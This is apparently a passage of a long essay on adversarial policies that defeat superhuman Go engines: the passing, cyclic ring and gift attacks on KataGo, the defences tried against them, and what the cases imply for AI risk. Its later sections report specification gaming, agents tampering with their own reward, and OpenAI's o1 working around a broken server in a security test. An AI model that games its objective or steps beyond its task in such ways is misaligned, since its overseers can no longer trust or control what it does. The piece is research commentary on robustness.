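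Critics objected that the passing attack exploits a scoring convention. A human with KataGo's position might also pass, expecting both players to remove the dead stones before counting. KataGo has optional features for playing against people under this convention, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems to be over. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo passed because it had learned to follow human custom, or because of its settings.

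Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned these features off and that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Those rules were slightly more lenient than plain Tromp-Taylor, because they removed dead stones from territory that would stay safe even if its owner passed every turn. KataGo could have made its territory safe in this sense, or captured the dead stones, before passing.

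The reply shows that the team did not train KataGo under one set of rules and score it under another. But KataGo trained under many combinations of rules. The combination used in these matches was at least as common as any other, but Wu estimates that it made up between a few per cent and 20% of the training data, depending on which rule differences one ignores. The network receives the current rules as an input, but it may have learned when to pass without taking enough account of them.

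The attack barely tests KataGo's skill at surrounding territory or capturing stones, and KataGo would have won these games under human scoring. However, a perfect player would know which rules applied and would not end a game while it was behind on points and could still win.

The removal test needs more care here, because changing the scoring rule would also turn the loss into a win, even though KataGo would still pass. Search prevents the pass without changing the rules or the reward, so the passing attack exploits a capability gap, though only in KataGo with little or no search.

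### A patch that created another weakness

The team then blocked the attack by adding a rule to KataGo's code that stopped it from passing while it had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched engine. The patch made little difference to KataGo's general strength. Against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move.

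But the patch caused a new problem in a seki, where whichever side plays first loses its stones. In one position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play inside the seki, so it loses its stones there and then loses the game by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary, which lost to the original KataGo, began setting up such positions repeatedly.

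This is closer to a specification effect than the original passing mistake was. If the ban on passing counts as part of the engine's instructions, even a perfect player in that position would have to make the losing move. More training or search could help the engine avoid such positions, but only a change to the rule would let it pass when it reaches one.

### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched engine produced a different adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this adversary builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but continues to treat them as safe until the adversary captures the whole ring.

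KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate in game 4 also fell too late, but that fight was much harder to read than a ring, which amateurs can defend.

Training this adversary took much more computation than training the first, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo's network. Much of it went into games in which KataGo searched deeply, because the team raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary used only 600 visits per move in the matches below.

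| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman above about 128 visits. A search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search clearly helps, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance because each has only 50 games. The results against the original KataGo also show that the adversary was not exploiting the patch.

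The cyclic attack fails the perfect-player test more clearly than the passing attack, because the loss does not depend on how the players treat dead stones. KataGo's reward for points cannot explain the loss either. In six sample games on the *Adversarial policies in Go* website, the adversary beat the patched KataGo, which was playing without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points, so KataGo did badly on both parts of its reward. More search reduced the losses without changing that reward, which also suggests a capability gap.

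### Other engines and human players

Wang and colleagues tried the same adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves. These win rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs would normally have almost no chance against either engine.

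People can use the method more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt.

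Pelrine won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap. In ordinary play, the best humans need a handicap against it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones and beat KataGo two games to one (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Most people in the Go world had expected him to lose.

KataGo's network does not learn between games, so the same attack can work repeatedly. A human opponent would probably stop falling for it after a few losses.

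### Why rings confuse the networks

Wu proposed an explanation under his online name, lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks a network learns something like walking along a group in every direction from a starting stone, counting the group's eyes and liberties until it reaches each end. Eyes are the enclosed points that keep a group alive, and liberties are the empty points next to it. In a ring, the walk never reaches an end, so the network counts the same eyes and liberties repeatedly.

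Counting eyes both clockwise and anticlockwise around a ring with only one eye would count that eye twice. Two eyes would make the group permanently safe, but this ring can still die. According to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, this error could make a network so confident because groups with two or more eyes live in nearly all the training data, whatever surrounds them. Having many liberties is a weaker guarantee, because a group with no eyes may still die if all the groups around it are safe.

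Wu estimated that the faulty method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Some of the rings it miscounts are alive anyway for other reasons. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that works for rings. Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that both had great difficulty with such groups.

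Wang and colleagues found some evidence inside the network, although it does not test the counting explanation directly. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a complete ring. The network's internal values were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Later training on rings changed the same channels. The network therefore reacts differently to a complete ring, but this does not show what it computes from the difference.

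### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023 a new KataGo network playing without search was winning 94.1% of its games against the original adversary. With 32 visits per move, it won all 50 test games.

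Wang and colleagues then continued to train the adversary against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, and it still won by capturing rings. The extra training took about half as much compute as the original attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, again tested adversaries against KataGo, using its later networks, and tried two other defences. They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, and they built a new engine with a vision transformer. In this type of network, unlike in a convolutional one, each point on the board can draw directly on information from every other point.

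| Engine | Defence | Visits per move | New cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from later attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
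| Vision transformer | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that a new cyclic attack worked against each engine. It does not rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

### Learning one attack at a time

The nine-round experiment shows most clearly how narrow the defences were. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training. With at least 16 visits per move, KataGo usually learned to beat that adversary and all the earlier ones. The next adversary then found a ring with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender.

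Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of its games against that version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repeated training had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, though the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

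Another adversary, whose attack doesn't involve rings, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. KataGo plays as if it could recapture, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that move illegal. The adversary can then rescue a group that had been dead.

Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack. As in the passing attack, KataGo loses because it fails to apply a rule that its network receives as an input. Another input marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift attack works less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searches deeply, perhaps because the loss follows soon after the mistake.

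### Network design and training data

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test whether convolution causes the problem with rings. They estimate that their engine played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. It had trained only on its own games, but at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

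Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the likely remaining cause. An engine that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that tests its judgement of rings. FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, also suggested in *Beyond the Board* that the strategic nature of Go might contribute.

A later experiment weakens the case that self-play is the only cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was a standard convolutional network, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, Ju and Wu's measure of "attack probability" was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one.

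The standard network was therefore highly vulnerable even though it had learned from human games. This fits Wu's view that the main problem is a shortage of examples, since large rings are also rare in human games. The mixed design seems to help, but these 24 games came from an existing adversary. KataGo also learned to resist that adversary and then lost to new ones, so the result does not show how the mixed network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

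### Defences in 2026

In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that adding examples by hand had mostly worked, and that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying research problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions.

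Wu attributes the difficulty to the number of possible combinations. The result of a race to capture can depend on the size of each group's eyes, which liberties the groups share, and whether there is a ko, and three or four groups may be involved at once. Even with many added examples, a large ring that combines these features in an unusual way can still mislead the network. Wu observed that people can often learn the main idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of most of the variations.

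KataGo released its first transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention rings. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks. The earlier vision transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not have solved the problem, though KataGo's networks are much stronger and benefit from years of added ring positions.

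### Whether more training closes every gap

KataGo's ordinary training made it superhuman without teaching it to judge rings. More of the same training would probably have helped only slowly, because rings were rare in self-play and the opponent usually didn't exploit KataGo's mistakes in them. An engine can therefore keep getting stronger on average while still having a serious weakness.

Training on rings reduced the gap, so the removal test still gives a clear result. But each repair worked best on positions like those the developers had added to the training data.

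The attacks also required more computation. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training on rings might eventually make finding a new attack computationally impractical. Tseng and colleagues thought that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go engine fully robust. They also suggested changing the training method, for example by having an engine play a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself.

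The main obstacle to collecting more attacks is the computation needed to find them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

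## What the Go cases are taken to show about AI risk

Writers on AI risk began drawing lessons from AlphaGo before its match with Lee Sedol had ended. They have since used Go engines both to reassure and to warn, and much of the disagreement is about whether what holds in Go also holds elsewhere.

### A simple objective in a closed world

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind present AlphaGo as a success. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They place AlphaGo's move 37 at the opposite end of the spectrum from specification gaming. The move surprised experts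 but helped AlphaGo win, which was what its developers wanted.

Move 37 is a good example of a strong optimizer pursuing a simple objective without doing harm, but Go makes the objective unusually easy to get right. The rules define a win exactly, and a program can check the result by counting the board. Krakovna and colleagues write that in other settings, designers can make false assumptions about the world, and an agent can sometimes interfere with its own reward, for example by taking over the computer that stores it. AlphaGo could only place a stone, pass or resign, so it could not change how the game was scored.

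Other writers also stress how limited Go is, but draw opposite conclusions. *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a guest essay in Scientific American, argues that people can remain valuable after machines win at any particular game, because people keep changing the rules and the measures of success. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016), a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, sees more danger in an open world. He points out that people fully understand the rules of Go and still could not follow AlphaGo's best moves. Where people don't know all the rules, he expects a superhuman AI to find solutions they could not understand even after seeing them. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the 11th century, who would not know how pressure relates to heat.

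Some writers question whether AlphaGo pursues winning at all. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* criticizes a common argument from evolution. The argument is that evolution optimized humans to pass on their genes, yet humans use contraception, so an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another.

In the comments, Sotala argued that AlphaGo's target stays the same because in every winning position it has more territory than its opponent. A commenter replied that winning positions vary with the opponent's tactics, much as survival depends on the hazards an animal faces. They also guessed that AlphaGo has no general drive to win, only a collection of habits that suit different situations. Sotala expected this too, but thought training would still push those habits towards winning.

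If Wu is right that KataGo's network learned a way of counting that works in almost every natural game, KataGo's trouble with rings fits the commenter's guess. But the search compares moves by their estimated results, so the engine as a whole pursues winning more directly than its network alone might.

### Unexpected but not unwanted

Yudkowsky wrote his article after game 2 and posted it during game 3. Professionals had thought Lee was doing well for much of the first two games, but Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along. He used this to illustrate two ideas. An *unforeseen maximum* is a best solution that the designers did not expect. *Edge instantiation* means that extreme solutions often lack features people think of as typical. Strong human players build a visible lead, but AlphaGo, whose objective did not include territory, seemed to win without one.

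Every game of that match ended in resignation, as VentureBeat noted a year later, so he had no final margins to use as evidence. AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie was a clearer example of what he described.

AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win, and it did. A slack move is therefore not specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because the engine still achieves the intended outcome. Yudkowsky argued that people had wrongly expected a strong player to keep a visible lead, not that AlphaGo's style was a failure. But the same process would have caused harm if, instead of the visible lead, the missing feature had been something its makers cared about.

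Edge instantiation explains only some of the slack moves. It fits those that made a win safer, because there the engine was optimizing hard, but not those that came from indifference. After game 4, Yudkowsky himself added that the games might have looked close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than superhuman efficiency.

He also thought AlphaGo illustrated how someone facing a smarter opponent may not realise they have lost until the end. He did not think AlphaGo was deceptively hiding its lead, because it probably had no model of human players and played as if against itself. In Go, observers can also use another engine to check who is ahead, as some did with DeepZenGo during the game with Ke Jie.

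### Go in lists of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna also compiled a master list of specification gaming examples, with contributions from other people. An April 2024 copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, only one of which is about Go. That entry, "Go pass", describes a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learns to pass forever if passing is allowed, and cites a 2019 talk by a programmer named Chew.

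It is unclear from the description what the program gained by passing, whereas the program in another entry pauses Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In Go, komi gives White the win on an empty board, so passing from the start would help White but lose the game for Black. Chew's program may have exploited a flaw in its training setup, or it may have failed to learn how to play.

The list does not include slack moves, game 4 or KataGo's losses. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, Krakovna says she means behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Her criteria would exclude slack moves, which achieve the intended result, and lost games, which fail to satisfy even the literal objective. But readers contributed some of the entries, so the absence of a case does not necessarily mean that Krakovna considered and rejected it.

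One entry that does not mention Go describes agents that plan using a learned model and choose plans that run through the parts of the environment the model represents worst. This behavior resembles the desperate moves of older Go engines. Baudiš found a similar tendency in Monte Carlo programs playing White in handicap games.

### Whether strong optimizers take everything they can

AlphaGo's careless endgames also came up in a discussion of what superintelligent AIs would do with the Sun. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) answers people who think such AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion,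 for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over.

The argument assumes that at least one such AI would keep taking energy instead of stopping when it had enough. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess engine that fights for every pawn. He accepts that someone could build a version that gives away pawns once it is sure of winning, but claims that doing so would not be simpler.

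A commenter replied that it is sometimes simpler. HexHex, an engine for the board game Hex with a design similar to AlphaGo's, learned only to win, and it often does not win as quickly as it could. Its developers tried penalizing long wins, but this either had no effect or made the engine weaker.

The commenter also cited the passing attack on KataGo, which is a poor example because KataGo loses the game by passing. A second commenter offered a better one, the careless endgames Redmond pointed out in AlphaGo's games against itself.

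The Go engines differ from the AI in Yudkowsky's essay because their goal can be fully met. If an AI's reward is the amount of energy it collects, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth always lowers that reward, however much energy it already has. AlphaGo's reward cannot exceed +1, so once a win is certain, taking more points does not increase it.

Once a win is secure, an engine that maximizes only its probability of winning has no reason to take extra points or to leave them. Even a small added reward, such as KataGo's for points, can be enough to make it take them. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in his essay. He expects training to produce AIs with many different goals, at least one of which would always reward using a little more energy.

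Even an agent whose goal can be fully met benefits from extra resources while its success is uncertain. AlphaGo gives up part of a large lead because its estimates are too noisy to detect the tiny added risk. A more precise engine would keep the points until it had read out the rest of the game and established that they could not affect the result. Such certainty is possible in Go because the game ends and the rules determine the winner. An AI acting in the world might never be certain that it had succeeded, so it could always have some reason to acquire more resources.

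Yudkowsky's essay also considers AIs that accept any result that is good enough. He argues that such an AI might not keep behaving this way, because building a second AI that maximizes without limit would also be good enough and might take the least effort. Go cannot test this argument, since no legal move lets an engine build a successor or rewrite itself.

He also argues more simply that a company whose AI did too little would build another one. Something like this has happened with Go engines. Wu added points to KataGo's objective partly to make it more useful for analysing games. The commenter who cited HexHex thought demand could also favour restraint, because businesses would rather have an AI that explains why a goal is hard to achieve than one that pursues it by extreme means.

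Yudkowsky's other main example is OpenAI's o1 model, which found a way around a broken server to complete a computer security test. The two examples are compatible because o1 had not yet reached its goal, and AlphaGo also plays hard while the result is in doubt. AlphaGo's play becomes indifferent only when the win is practically certain.

Readers of a retitled copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, also argued about chess. One pointed out that a player who only wants to capture three pawns from Stockfish can easily do so. Another replied that such a player gives up chances of winning in exchange for the pawns, which improves Stockfish's chances, and that the pawns are worthless once the game is lost. Someone else called this circular reasoning.

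The reply also applies to AlphaGo's slack moves. Its opponents could keep a few extra points only because those points no longer affected the result. A strong optimizer may therefore leave something behind, but not necessarily what others need. Yudkowsky meant his essay to refute only the argument from the size of the solar system, and the Go examples do not overcome his objection to it. They do weaken his claim that a system that searches well for a win will by default fight for every pawn.

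### Failing while confident

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, include game 4 in a timeline of AI failures, noting only that a "World champion-level Go playing AI lost a game". The next entry is a fatal accident involving a self-driving car. They conclude from the timeline that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it, and predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable.

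This conclusion is true of any Go engine that plays imperfectly, but it can't be used to estimate how often the engine will fail or how much harm will result. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker do distinguish today's specialised systems from a future superintelligence, whose first serious failure might leave no chance to recover. AlphaGo, a specialised system, won its next game two days after its loss.

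Game 4 also undermined part of Yudkowsky's article. He had written that anyone who thinks they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume they are wrong, just as they should if they think they see an exploitable pattern in share prices. After the loss, he added that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He used the term *Kasparov Window*, after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, for the stage at which an engine is partly superhuman but has flaws that people can learn to exploit. He thought this stage might last longer than he had expected, although chess engines had left it years earlier.

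Go engines were still part of the discussion about AI risk years later, when Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo with the cyclic attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) contrasts his success with Lee Sedol's description of Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated".

The cyclic attack is also much stronger evidence than game 4 that a superhuman system can be confidently wrong. KataGo rates a win as almost certain for most of a game that the attack nearly always wins. In game 4, AlphaGo put its chance of winning at about 70%, and an engine with accurate estimates should lose three in ten such games, although how late AlphaGo's estimate fell does suggest a fault.

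Wang and colleagues conclude that making a system more capable does not always make it robust enough to perform reliably in unusual or hostile conditions. They warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as they know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before. A serious fault can thus go undiscovered through years of public use. But Wang's team found the weaknesses by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and an attacker might not have such access to a trading system or a car.

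Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be an unusually good place to build a robust system. The cyclic attack gave them a clear first target, and people understand it well enough to teach beginners to defend against it. They hoped a solution in Go would be a starting point for other AI systems. Their defences helped but did not stop new attacks, so Go's exact rules are less reassuring than they first seem. Still, a Go engine faces an opponent trying to make it fail, so these results apply more to systems that face attackers than to other systems.
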